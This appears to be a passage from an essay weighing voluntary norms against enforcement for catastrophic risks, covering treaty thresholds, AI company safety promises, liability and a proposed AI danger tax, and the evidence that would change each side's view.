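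The condition for an agreement to take effect also matters. The Montreal Protocol took effect once at least 11 parties, accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals, had joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because all 44 states on a list must ratify it, and some have not. A lower threshold prevents one reluctant state from blocking an agreement, but it can leave dangerous states outside. Anthropic's promise to match its close rivals' safety measures has the same weakness as the test-ban treaty, since one careless rival can cancel it.

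Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even when they have promised nothing, but it works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 0.1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $0.5 billion (0.1 percent of what it is worth), so it has only a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Nielsen proposes considering an "AI danger tax", which a government could collect before any disaster. This would avoid the problem that a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage, but officials would have to estimate the risk, and a tax that was too high could discourage useful work.

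Norms can make these measures easier to accept. Bostrom's preventive policing would apply only to acts that almost everyone condemns, so enforcers need a shared norm to know what to prevent. Inspectors also depend on insiders willing to speak up. There was no strong evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program until a defector provided it. A scientist who thinks the rules are fair is more likely to report a colleague. People may also be more willing to do their part if they expect others to face penalties, as in the Ethiopian forests.

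### What would change each side's mind?

A defender of norms should support much stronger enforcement if someone discovered a cheap way for ordinary people to kill millions, because no norm restrains everyone. An earlier sign that stronger enforcement was needed would be a steady rise in the damage small groups can do, the trend Hanson looked for. Other signs would be the discovery of a large secret breach of a norm that people seemed to be following, or several AI companies abandoning their 2026 promises as soon as keeping them meant falling behind.

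A defender of enforcement should rely more on norms if states or companies kept an expensive promise for many years when they could have broken it secretly and without punishment. This is hard to observe, but opened archives or former insiders could reveal it. Enforcement itself could also fail. Governments might use powers meant for preventing catastrophes against journalists and political opponents, or inspected laboratories might have just as many serious accidents as similar uninspected ones.

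Some of this evidence would come too late, because a catastrophe under voluntary norms or a permanent tyranny under enforcement would leave little chance to try something else. Both sides therefore have reason to support trials that a government can still reverse, such as introducing laboratory inspections in some regions before others and publishing the results.
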